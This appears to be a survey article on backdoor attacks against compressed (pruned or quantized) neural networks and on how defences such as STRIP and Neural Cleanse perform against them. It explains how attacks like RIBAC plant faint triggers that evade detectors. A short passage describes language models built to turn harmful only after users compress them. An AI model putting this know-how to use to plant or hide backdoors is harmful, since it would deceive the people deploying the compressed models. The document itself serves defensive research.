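# How Backdoor Defences Perform on Compressed Neural Networks

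## Backdoors and compressed networks

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network gives the answers its owner expects. Researchers have tested several kinds of defence, mostly on uncompressed networks that store each weight (a number adjusted during training) in 32 bits. Engineers often compress networks for phones and cameras by removing weights or storing them in fewer bits, so that the networks fit the device's memory and power limits. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) describe a mismatch between the version of a network that researchers use to evaluate defences and the version that companies deploy.

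Whether a defence still works on the compressed network depends on how the defence works. It also depends on how the backdoor was inserted, because that determines which versions of the network anyone can test.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the usual example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To the training data they added pictures of stop signs bearing a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, with the label "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

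A backdoored network's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly, which is 89.3% here, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that get the label the attacker wants, which is 90.3% here. A customer who tests the network on a private set of photographs measures only clean accuracy, since none of those photographs has the sticker. Clean accuracy is an average, so it hides some damage. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, partly offset by a gain on warning signs. But the customer would need an honestly trained network for comparison to notice this, and someone looking for a network is unlikely to have one already.

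Counting test images that already belong to the attacker's target class can inflate ASR. In a task with ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the test images belong to that class, and a clean network would put them there with or without a trigger, so ASR would start from roughly 10% instead of zero. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) therefore exclude these images in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*.

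The stop-sign attack affects only one class of sign, but research on compact models mostly uses broader attacks. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input goes to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, each true class goes to its own different target. Gu and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, using a trigger that shifts each label to the next digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4. Their network gave the shifted label to more than 99% of triggered images. When all the classes share one trigger, an all-to-all attack can hardly succeed more often than the network classifies correctly, because the target label depends on the true class. A defence that looks for one suspicious class among many has one to find under an all-to-one attack, but perhaps none under an all-to-all attack.

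Gu and colleagues also examined the last convolutional layer of one of their traffic-sign networks (convolutional layers extract visual features from the image). They found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. A defender could target these neurons. The finding also raises the question of how compressing the network affects them.

### Making a network smaller

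Networks tolerate a surprising amount of removal. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, went through 81 papers and found that dropping the smallest weights compresses a network substantially without reducing its accuracy. (They also found the papers so inconsistent in their methods that it was hard to say which pruning technique is best.)

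Pruning amounts to applying a binary mask M to the network's weights W. The mask has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to drop, and the pruned network uses the element-by-element product M ⊙ W. For example, if the weights are 0.34, −0.02, 0.51 and 0.07 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, the pruned weights are 0.34, 0, 0.51 and 0. Half of the weights remain, so the compression ratio is 2×.

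Pruning methods choose the mask by scoring each weight. The simplest score is the weight's absolute size; other methods train an importance score or measure how much a weight contributes to the network's activations or gradients. Pruning usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so engineers train the remaining weights a little further and often repeat the cycle. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, leaving zeros scattered through the weight matrix, which ordinary hardware may not process any faster. Structured pruning avoids that problem by removing whole neurons, filters or channels. Scores such as absolute size are calculated without regard to triggers, so whether an existing backdoor survives depends on which weights carry it. However, whoever chooses the mask can do so with a backdoor in mind.

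Quantization keeps all the weights and stores each one less precisely. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, put the saving from 32 to 8 bits at a factor of 4 in memory and a factor of 16 in the cost of matrix multiplication. The method lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. For a weight w and a grid with step s, the quantized weight is

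q(w) = s × round(w / s)

If a weight is 0.34 and the quantization step is 0.1, dividing the weight by the step gives 3.4, which rounds to 3. The device stores the integer 3, which represents 0.3, so the rounding error is 0.04. For a weight within the range of the grid, the error is at most half a step, or 0.05. A weight outside that range is set to the nearest grid point, and its error can be larger. A weight of 0.26 is also stored as 3, so after quantization it cannot be distinguished from the weight that was 0.34.

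The step depends on the number of bits, b. In the common symmetric version that Pandey and Ye use, the step is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. If the largest weight is 0.7, four bits give 0.7/7, the step of 0.1 used above. Eight bits give 0.7/127, or about 0.0055, and the weight of 0.34 then moves by less than 0.002. So 8-bit storage (INT8) barely changes any single weight, while 4-bit storage (INT4) can change it noticeably.

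Quantization tools commonly quantize the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, in the same way. Activations depend on the input, so the tool either computes their step while the network runs or estimates it beforehand from a sample of images, the calibration set. Engineers can quantize a finished network without retraining it (post-training quantization), or they can train the network with simulated rounding so that it adapts. The second method takes more effort and helps most at low bit-widths.

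Anyone who has a network's weights and knows the quantization grid can calculate every rounding error before quantization. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) based an attack on this.

Distillation trains a new, small network to reproduce the class probabilities that a large network assigns to each input. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the small network usually also learns from the correct labels, and training uses a weighted average of the two objectives.

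### Who compresses, and who can test

The simplest case is an ordinary backdoor that survives compression. An attacker trains the backdoor into a full-size network, as in the stop-sign example, and the trigger works from the start. The customer then compresses the network without knowing about the backdoor. In Pandey and Ye's scenario, the customer is also the defender, who obtains a network from an outside source, quantizes it, and runs the backdoor tests on the quantized version. This defender could test either version but has no clean original, since the full-size network had the backdoor from the beginning. Quantization alone does not protect against such a backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) includes an ordinary backdoored network as a control, and its ASR on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, stayed close to 100% at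 every precision tested.

An attacker can also insert the backdoor during compression. In *RIBAC*, Phan, Shi and colleagues (2022) assume that the full-size network is clean and has passed its tests, and that the attacker is whoever prunes it, such as an outside compression service. They consider this assumption more realistic because large pretrained networks tend to come from trusted developers or be carefully checked, while compressed networks are checked less carefully and go straight onto users' devices. Testing the original cannot reveal a backdoor added later, so the compact model is the one to test. A customer who kept the original can compare the two networks, but it is doubtful how much this would help. Two networks of similar accuracy mostly agree on ordinary inputs, pruning alone can explain a few disagreements, and the customer does not have the trigger.

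The remaining possibility is that compression itself switches the backdoor on. Tian and colleagues describe an attack involving three parties. A malicious trainer publishes a full-size network. A tester, such as the maintainer of a public model repository, examines it with good detection methods and passes it. A deployer then downloads the network, compresses it with standard tools, checks that its accuracy is still acceptable, and ships it. The trainer wants the full-size network to predict an image's true label y with or without the trigger, and the compressed network to predict y without the trigger and the target class t with it.

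In this scenario, an unwitting deployer compresses the network, and the tester sees only the full-size version. The full-size network behaves like a clean one, but the attacker has shaped its weights so that compression activates the backdoor. In the 2026 study that supplied the control above, the ASR of quantization-activated networks on the same photographs was negligible at 32 bits and rose sharply after 8-bit quantization. On CIFAR-10, another standard set of small images, 8-bit quantization was not enough to activate the backdoor in one architecture, VGG16, so the effect depends on the network and the task.

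Researchers have applied the idea to language models, sometimes changing what counts as a trigger. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes language models that turn harmful after a user downloads and prunes them. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), the attacker does not need to alter the input, because quantization alone sets off the behaviour. Such attacks fall outside the narrower definition of a backdoor, which requires a trigger in the input. A defence that searches inputs for a trigger, or tries to reconstruct one from the network, has no obvious way to catch them.

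The advice to defenders depends on the attack scenario. Tian and colleagues recommend testing the compressed model that will actually run, because a compression-activated backdoor looks harmless in the full-size version. Pandey and Ye also recommend testing the compressed model, but they tell defenders to run their detectors before quantization as well, because the one detector that worked at full precision in their experiments failed on INT8 models. A defender who does not know which attack to expect needs both tests, but cannot run the full-precision test if the network arrives already compressed.

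### Defences and their error rates

Input filtering checks each input for signs of a trigger at run time. The best-known example, STRIP, blends the input with other images and measures whether the network's prediction stays suspiciously constant. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Model inspection checks whether a trained network has a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs the smallest pattern that would push images into each class.

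Fine-pruning changes the network, so the natural measures of its success are the ASR and clean accuracy that remain afterwards. Filters and inspection methods are measured by their detection rate and false positive rate. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models (or triggered inputs) that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem for input filters. At a rate of 1%, a filter on a camera that sees 10,000 signs a day raises about 100 false alarms daily.

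Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. Suppose an inspection method gives three backdoored models scores of 3.1, 2.4 and 1.2, and three clean models scores of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.7. With a threshold of 2.0, it catches two of the three backdoored models and flags no clean ones. With a threshold of 1.0, it catches all three but also flags one clean model.

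AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies, so it does not depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. In the example, the backdoored model has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean models above backdoored ones.

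The distinction between AUC and detection rate matters in practice for compressed networks. If quantization halved every score in the example, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but no model would reach the old threshold of 2.0, and the detection rate would drop from two in three to zero. A new threshold would fix that detector. If quantization instead gave all six models the same score, the detection rate at the old threshold could also be zero, but the AUC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate the backdoored models from the clean ones.

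## Building a backdoor into a pruned network

RIBAC, short for Robust and Imperceptible Backdoor Attack against Compact DNN (deep neural network), is the main attack designed for pruned networks and tested against several defences. Phan and colleagues presented it in 2022 at ECCV, a computer vision conference. In their scenario, the attacker receives a clean full-size network to prune and returns a smaller one with a backdoor in it. The customer will presumably check that the returned network is small enough and still accurate, so the backdoor must not make it much larger or less accurate.

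### The objective

RIBAC treats pruning and backdooring as one optimisation problem. With W for the weights and M for the pruning mask, the attacker looks for the weights, mask and trigger τ that

minimise L(W ⊙ M, x, y) + β × L(W ⊙ M, clip(x + τ), t)

while M keeps no more than a fixed number of weights and no entry of τ is larger than 4/255.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction moves away from the desired label. The first term, the clean loss, is low when the pruned network gives an ordinary image x its true label y. The second term, the trigger loss, is low when the same network gives the target class t to the same image with the trigger added. The clip function keeps pixel values in their valid range, and β sets how much the trigger loss counts.

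The bound of 4/255 makes the trigger hard to see. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can only move between 116 and 124. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, unlike a yellow square on a stop sign. According to the *Supplementary Material for "RIBAC"*, tighter bounds of 1/255 to 3/255 lowered both clean accuracy and ASR, and 5/255 brought no further gain. Each target class has its own trigger, which is important for the results below.

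Phan and colleagues argue that pruning and backdooring a network in sequence wastes part of it, because neither step accounts for the other's goal. Ordinary pruning may remove small weights that would help push a triggered image into the target class, and backdoor training that starts afterwards can use only the weights that remain. Their method, RIBAC, instead learns an importance score for each weight from the losses on clean and triggered images, and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer.

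When Phan and colleagues updated the mask, weights and trigger at once, clean accuracy fell. RIBAC therefore learns the mask first and then adjusts the weights. Both stages update the trigger and use the same two losses.

### Results against the sequential methods

For the sequential baselines, Phan and colleagues used WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), an existing attack whose trigger is a slight elastic warp of the image. The attack applies the same warp to every image.

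One baseline trains the WaNet backdoor into a sparse network with random weights. Another prunes a clean trained network and then trains the backdoor into it. The last trains the backdoor into a full-size network and then prunes it. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent. At 32× compression, about 3% of the weights remain.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2× | CIFAR-10, 32× | Tiny-ImageNet, 2× | Tiny-ImageNet, 32× |
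|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sparse network, then WaNet | 93.97 / 93.63 | 89.25 / 88.59 | 61.85 / 60.97 | 50.16 / 49.28 |
| Prune clean network, then WaNet | 93.45 / 93.03 | 90.90 / 89.99 | 58.83 / 58.25 | 54.28 / 53.06 |
| WaNet, then prune | 93.24 / 92.89 | 39.14 / 38.93 | 59.84 / 59.29 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| RIBAC | 94.16 / 100.00 | 92.39 / 100.00 | 60.19 / 99.31 | 54.99 / 99.28 |

RIBAC's lead over the best baseline in clean accuracy is small. At 32×, it is about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. At 2× on Tiny-ImageNet, the random sparse network does better than RIBAC.

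The comparison with pruning without a backdoor matters more to a customer. At 32× compression, dropping the smallest weights gave 91.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.64% on Tiny-ImageNet, while pruning by learned importance scores gave 93.05% and 53.42%. RIBAC's accuracy falls between these on both datasets, so an accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor.

The row for WaNet followed by pruning probably exaggerates the harm of pruning after the backdoor is inserted. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so the 0.50% accuracy is what random guessing would score, while a network pruned at the same ratio without a backdoor still classified more than half of the images correctly. Phan and colleagues mention no further training after pruning in this baseline. A network that loses 97% of its weights and isn't retrained could well collapse, with or without a backdoor. If that is what happened, which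 is an inference from their description, the row mostly measures the effect of skipping a step that engineers normally take.

### The gain of 46 points

Phan and colleagues report an ASR advantage of up to 46.22 points for RIBAC. At 32× on Tiny-ImageNet, RIBAC reaches 99.28%, while the strongest baseline reaches 53.06%. They do not label the comparison as all-to-all, but RIBAC's figures in it exactly match those they list elsewhere for the all-to-all attack.

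In that setting, the two attacks require the network to do different things. Suppose the attacker wants cats labelled as deer and dogs labelled as frogs. WaNet applies the same warp to both animals, so the attack fails if the network misclassifies a cat as a dog and outputs "frog". With RIBAC, the attacker already knows that the picture shows a cat and adds the trigger for "deer", so the network only needs to recognise the trigger.

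WaNet's ASR should therefore follow its clean accuracy, while RIBAC's should not. This explanation is an inference, since neither paper draws the comparison, but the figures in both fit it well. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran report an ASR of 99.55% for the all-to-one attack and 93.36% for the all-to-all attack, just below the clean accuracy of 94.43%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs that they sorted into eight classes, the ASR falls from 99.33% for all-to-one to 78.58% for all-to-all, where clean accuracy is 78.73%. They attribute the drop to the target label varying between inputs.

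RIBAC's figures support the same conclusion. At 32× compression on Tiny-ImageNet, the network classifies only 54.99% of ordinary images correctly, yet it gives 99.28% of triggered images the label that follows their true class, so the trigger must be supplying that label.

An all-to-one comparison would be fairer, since both attacks would then need only one target. Phan and colleagues list an all-to-one ASR on Tiny-ImageNet of 99.00% for WaNet without compression and 99.72% for RIBAC at 32× compression. They give no all-to-one result for WaNet on a pruned network, so the fair gain at 32× is unknown, but most of the 46 points would probably disappear. Their other large figure, a gain of 40.64 points over earlier attacks on uncompressed networks, has the same problem, because the best of those attacks was also measured all-to-all, with an ASR of 59% and a clean accuracy of 58%.

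RIBAC may still be the more useful attack in practice. An attacker with a trigger for every class can make the network assign any image to any class, whereas WaNet's all-to-all attack maps each class to one fixed target. But the RIBAC attacker has to choose the right trigger for each image.

### Pruning first can also work

The comparison with WaNet changes the trigger, the pruning criterion and the order of operations at once. An earlier attack from the same group helps to separate their effects. *Invisible and Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Compressed Deep Neural Networks* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, ICASSP 2022) prunes a clean network in the usual way, by removing the smallest weights. For each target class, it then computes a faint pattern that pushes images towards that class in the pruned network, and trains the network further with these patterns as triggers. The patterns are bounded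 by 8/255, twice RIBAC's bound.

This attack prunes the network before adding the backdoor. That order did poorly in the RIBAC comparison, but it works very well here. On CIFAR-10, with 95% of the weights removed (20× compression), the attack reached an ASR of 99.95% and a clean accuracy of 92.32%, compared with 92.81% for the same network pruned without a backdoor. With 99% of the weights removed, ASR was still 99.80% and clean accuracy was 89.91%, compared with 90.69%. A visible 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner did about as well, with an ASR of 99.78%.

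An ASR near 100% does not require joint optimisation. Joint optimisation may allow a fainter trigger or save some clean accuracy, but the two papers use different networks and bounds, so comparing their figures cannot show whether it does. Testing this would require giving the sequential method RIBAC's kind of trigger, one per target at 4/255, and retraining after every pruning step.

Phan and colleagues also tested random triggers under the same bound of 8/255 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. With half of the weights removed, random triggers reached an ASR of 98.20%. With 99% removed, they reached only 47.52%, while computed triggers still reached 98.85%. The paper's explanation is that a very sparse network has little capacity left to learn to tell a random trigger from noise. A computed trigger already moves images close to the boundary of the target class, so the network has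 to change less.

### Would the trigger fool a clean pruned network?

If, as that explanation suggests, a computed pattern moves images most of the way to the target class before any backdoor training, it might move some of them all the way.

Researchers call such a pattern a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes a network misclassify many different images even if nobody has tampered with the network. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) describes a backdoor trigger as a universal perturbation for which the attacker has also prepared the network. How much of RIBAC's ASR would the perturbation achieve without that preparation?

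In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) computed one universal perturbation for each class of CIFAR-10, with a bound of 10/255. On an unpruned clean network, these put 55% of images into the chosen class on average. That figure includes images already in the chosen class, so the true effect is somewhat smaller. Removing the least active neurons after training gave no general protection and seemed to make the network easier to fool for some classes, particularly birds, cats and ships.

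RIBAC's bound is much tighter, so success on a clean network at 4/255 would probably be lower, but it would be rash to assume that the rate is close to zero. Phan and colleagues report only clean accuracy for the networks they pruned without a backdoor, so the control is missing. The ICASSP paper has a similar gap. It computes the triggers on a clean pruned network before any backdoor training, which is the ideal time to measure their effect, but reports ASR only after that training.

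One of RIBAC's own experiments strengthens the case for the control. Phan and colleagues kept all the weights at their clean values and learned only the mask and the triggers. Even so, ASR was very high, and clean accuracy dropped only slightly. The mask may have created a backdoor from clean weights by removing whatever suppressed the trigger's effect, or the triggers may have been ordinary adversarial perturbations that would have worked on almost any pruned version of the network. Measuring ASR only on the backdoored network cannot distinguish these explanations.

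A suitable control would prune the same clean network to the same size without adding a backdoor, compute new triggers for it at 4/255, and measure how often they succeed. Reusing RIBAC's triggers on this control network would be easier, but a low success rate would be hard to interpret, because a pattern tuned to one network can fail on another for reasons unrelated to backdoors. For example, Matachana and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a network pruned during training were only about half as harmful to the unpruned one.

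*When the World Lies* (2026), a study of backdoors in world models, did run at least the easier control by applying the same trigger to clean models. World models are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, and so help to control simulated robots. In one walking task, the clean model scored 940 with or without the trigger. In the Reacher task, success fell from 81% to 52%, but the robot's actions showed no alignment with the attacker's target. The trigger disturbed the clean model without steering it, which could not have been determined from performance alone.

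A high ASR does not prove that a given pattern uses the backdoor, even in a network that certainly has one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that standard adversarial attacks aimed at the backdoor's target class often succeeded without guidance towards the backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) proposes that "natural backdoors" are common in networks trained only on clean data. A defender who sees only the network and a working trigger may be unable to tell these from backdoors planted by an attacker.

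The missing control affects how to read the defence results. Phan and colleagues report that RIBAC gets past STRIP, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and GradCAM, a tool that maps which parts of an image drive a prediction. If the same kind of trigger worked almost as well on a network pruned without a backdoor, fine-pruning would have no special neurons to remove, and Neural Cleanse's negative result could be correct. If it worked on only a few per cent of images with such a network, the defences would really have failed.

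This doubt applies to RIBAC's optimised triggers and much less to pruned networks in general. There is no particular reason to expect a random pattern at 8/255 to send images to the attacker's class, so when it does so 98% of the time, the training must have caused it. Attackers can evidently build real backdoors into pruned networks.

### Attacks from 2025

*Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) resembles RIBAC in that the attacker alters an existing network. The attack targets transformers, the architecture behind most language models, whose layers contain several parallel units called attention heads. The attacker prunes one head and inserts a separately trained malicious head in its place, without retraining the rest of the network. ASR exceeded 99.55% on image and text classification. However, pruning only makes room for the backdoor and the architecture stays unchanged, so the attack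 provides little evidence about how defences perform on compact models.

In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2025) leave the pruning to the user. Their compression-activated backdoor is set off by a common hardware-friendly scheme that keeps two of every four neighbouring weights. Average ASR was below 5% before pruning and above 95% afterwards. Unlike RIBAC's attacker, who can pick any mask that suits the backdoor, this attacker has to know in advance which weights the user's software will keep. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, which applies a similar idea to language models, the attacker estimates which weights are likely to be pruned and places the harmful behaviour in the others.

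## Filtering inputs: the STRIP test

An input filter only has to stop triggered inputs while the network is in use, so it does not need to establish whether the network has a backdoor. The missing control in the RIBAC experiments is therefore less of a problem here than for other defences. If a faint pattern makes a network classify a cat as a deer, a filter should flag the picture whether the pattern triggers a planted backdoor or is an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

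*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) filters inputs by relying on a property that most attackers want, that the trigger works on any image. Changing the rest of a triggered image should therefore not affect the prediction, while similar changes to a clean image should affect it greatly.

### How STRIP scores an input

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a backdoored network that reads handwritten digits. A small square in the corner of an image triggers the backdoor and makes the network predict a 7. They blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. Without the square, the prediction changed with the picture they blended in, but with the square, the network classified every blend as a 7.

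For each incoming image x, STRIP does the following:

1. It makes N copies of x and blends each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a set that the defender has kept.
2. It runs the N blended images through the network and records the class probabilities for each.
3. It computes the entropy of each prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and averages the N values.
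4. It flags x if the average is at or below a threshold.

If yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for the nth blended image, the score is

H(x) = −(1/N) × Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

With ten classes, a prediction that gives each class 10% has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the highest possible value. A prediction that gives one class 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine has an entropy of about 0.11 bits. A triggered image should have an entropy near the bottom of this range.

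STRIP computes the entropy of each prediction separately, so the score depends on how confident the network is about each blend and not, as the digit example suggests, on whether the blends get the same label. Suppose the network labels four blends as 5, 3, 0 and 7, with 99% confidence each time. The score is 0.11 bits, the same as if it had labelled all four as 7 with that confidence. (Averaging the four predictions first and then taking the entropy would give about 2 bits.) STRIP therefore relies on blending to make the network unsure about clean images. Blending usually does this, but how unsure the network becomes varies. In the 2019 experiments, clean images had a mean score of about 1 bit on CIFAR-10 and only about 0.2 bits on handwritten digits.

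Pruning and quantization can change a network's confidence without changing many of its labels, so a compact model may need its own threshold. The defender can set one using only clean images. Gao and colleagues score a sample of clean images, treat the scores as normally distributed, and choose the threshold that would flag a given share of them, such as 1%. On CIFAR-10, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the threshold at about 0.27, close to the 0.28 they report.

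### The original results

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each setting, with 100 blends per image. The table gives their results for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
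| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

These were very good results for 2019, although the triggers were mostly conspicuous. The weakest result came from the digits, where clean inputs have low scores, which leaves little room for a threshold. When Gao and colleagues tried an even lower false positive rate with the square trigger, the threshold came out negative. Entropy is never negative, so the filter would flag nothing.

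Some of the misses were harmless because the trigger had failed. In a separate test with a shallow network, Gao and colleagues examined ten triggered images that STRIP had let through, and the network had assigned only four of them to the attacker's target class. A fair count of misses would leave out images whose trigger failed, particularly for attacks with a low ASR.

STRIP has a known weakness against triggers that work only on images of certain classes, because blending in a second image disturbs the information that the backdoor depends on. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor on CIFAR-10. With the trigger added, the network classified 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes as "horse", but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The scores of clean and triggered images still had visibly different distributions, but a defender who has never seen a triggered image would not know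 where to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is ineffective in this case.

An attacker can also train the network to evade the filter. In another experiment, the attacker trained it to give random labels to blends that contain the trigger. ASR stayed at 99.95%, and the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped. But the clean scores also rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. A defender would notice this rise when setting the threshold.

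### RIBAC's faint trigger

Phan and colleagues ran STRIP on their pruned networks and found that triggered images had entropies in a similar range to clean ones. They show this in a chart but report no detection rate or AUC. Two sets of entropies can cover the same range and still be distributed differently, so STRIP might do somewhat better than chance. But a filter that must keep false alarms near 1% needs the entropies of triggered images to lie almost entirely below those of clean images, and they evidently did not.

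RIBAC's use of a separate trigger for each target class probably does not explain the result. STRIP requires triggers that work on any image, and each of RIBAC's is meant to. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a network with ten triggers, one per class. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any class.

The explanation that Phan and colleagues give is that the trigger is too faint to survive blending. Take a pixel with the value 120 that the trigger raises by 4, to 124. STRIP blends the image with a clean one whose pixel at that position is 200. If each image has half the weight, the result is 162 with the trigger and 160 without it. The blend has reduced the trigger from 4/255 to 2/255. (They do not state the blending weights. If STRIP added both images at full weight, the trigger would keep its size except where pixels reached the maximum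 of 255, and this explanation would be weaker.)

Phan and colleagues measured a lower ASR with bounds of 1/255 to 3/255, a range that includes a halved trigger. Their tests do not settle whether halving the trigger would lower the ASR under STRIP, because each network had learned its trigger at the reduced bound it was tested with. STRIP gives a weakened trigger to a network that learned the full-strength version, and such a network might respond well to half the trigger or ignore it.

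Half-weight blending also halves the strength of every other trigger. A white square on a black background drops from 255 to about 128, and STRIP still detects it. Detection therefore depends on whether the weakened trigger can still determine the prediction, and the second image may interfere with that independently of the loss of strength. To separate these effects, one could measure ASR twice, first with the half-strength trigger on unblended images and then with the full-strength trigger added to blends of two clean images. If the half-strength trigger works on unblended images but the full-strength trigger fails on blends, the second image is causing the failure.

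### Is compression responsible?

Phan and colleagues tested STRIP with a new kind of trigger on a pruned network, so either the trigger or the pruning could have caused STRIP to fail. Results on other networks suggest it was the trigger.

STRIP fails in much the same way on uncompressed networks when the attacker uses WaNet, the warping attack from the RIBAC comparison. Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies resembled those of clean models for both all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. They attribute this to blending, which breaks the warp. After blending, only half of the picture's content is warped, so the result is not a warped version of any image. The training may also have made the trigger more fragile. Nguyen and Tran trained their networks to ignore warps other than the attacker's, and on CIFAR-10 the network correctly classified 93.55% of images with such a warp. A network trained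 this way would plausibly ignore a half-warped blend too.

Compression does not necessarily defeat STRIP. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that images with a visible white square as the trigger had low entropies on a backdoored 8-bit network, just as on a backdoored full-precision one. Pandey and Ye found that STRIP failed on their quantized networks, but it had already failed on the same networks at full precision.

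Network size might still have some effect. Gao and colleagues found that STRIP worked less well on a shallow CIFAR-10 network than on a deeper one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 0.6% of triggered images on the shallow network and none on the deeper one. They suggest that a network with more parameters learns the trigger more firmly. A miss rate of 0.6% is still low, though, and even the deeper network was small by current standards, with 308,394 parameters. Phan and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18, which has roughly 11 million parameters, so about 350,000 remain at 32× compression. STRIP can evidently work on networks of that size, at least when they are trained at that size from the start.

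WaNet's success, however, does not show that faintness alone defeats STRIP, because a warp can change pixels near a sharp edge by far more than 4/255. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that was 90% transparent and almost invisible. ASR was 99.93%, and STRIP missed only 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. But a trigger with that transparency can still change a pixel by up to about 25 levels out of 255, six times RIBAC's bound. STRIP may start to fail somewhere between those two levels, or its success may depend more on how the attacker trains the network than on how much the trigger changes each pixel.

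Two further tests would settle most of this. One is running STRIP on an unpruned network with RIBAC's kind of trigger at 4/255. If STRIP also misses the triggered images there, pruning is not needed to explain the failure. The other is running STRIP on a heavily pruned network with a visible patch as the trigger. For now, RIBAC most likely evades STRIP because its trigger does not survive blending, and it would probably do so without compression.

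### Newer input filters

Several filters published since 2023 replace blending with other changes to the input or the network. *SCALE-UP* (2023) makes brightened copies of an image by multiplying all its pixel values, then measures the share of copies that keep the original label. A high share suggests a trigger. The filter needs only the network's outputs and can run without clean images.

Brightening could suit faint triggers better than blending does, because it enlarges the trigger. If the trigger raises a pixel from 120 to 124, doubling gives 248 instead of 240, a difference of 8. But pixel values cannot exceed 255, so doubling either 200 or 204 gives 255, which erases the trigger at that pixel. The little evidence on faint triggers is not encouraging. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports very similar SCALE-UP scores for clean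 and triggered images, but the test used just 20 images from a single class.

*IBD-PSC* (2024) alters the network instead of the image, by amplifying the parameters of batch normalization layers, which rescale the activations between other layers. When it does this, the network's confidence stays much more uniform for triggered images than for clean ones. The paper reports good results against thirteen attacks. *TED++* (2025) screens inputs by their internal representations, layer by layer.

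A still newer detector, by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, has an average detection rate above 99.5% on each dataset, with false positive rates below 2%. However, it finds poisoned samples in training data, and a customer who receives a finished network from a compression service usually cannot access the data the service used.

It is unclear how well these newer filters work on pruned or quantized networks, and their designs give some reason for caution. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC push the network outside its normal operating range, but many quantized networks clip activations to the range seen in the calibration set. Brightened images or amplified parameters could exceed that range, so predictions might change for reasons unrelated to a trigger. IBD-PSC also has a more basic problem, because deployment tools often merge batch normalization into neighbouring layers to save computation,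 which leaves no separate parameters to amplify.

The amount of computation also matters on small devices. Input filtering needs less than retraining a network does, and *TED++* describes it as efficient and well suited to settings with limited resources. But STRIP repeats the prediction for every blend. Gao and colleagues found ten blends sufficient on GTSRB, and checking an image then took 6.1 milliseconds on their graphics processor, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary prediction. A camera that cannot process the blends in parallel would have to make eleven predictions per image instead of one, which could cancel much of the speed gained by compressing the network.

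## Fine-pruning and repair of the weights

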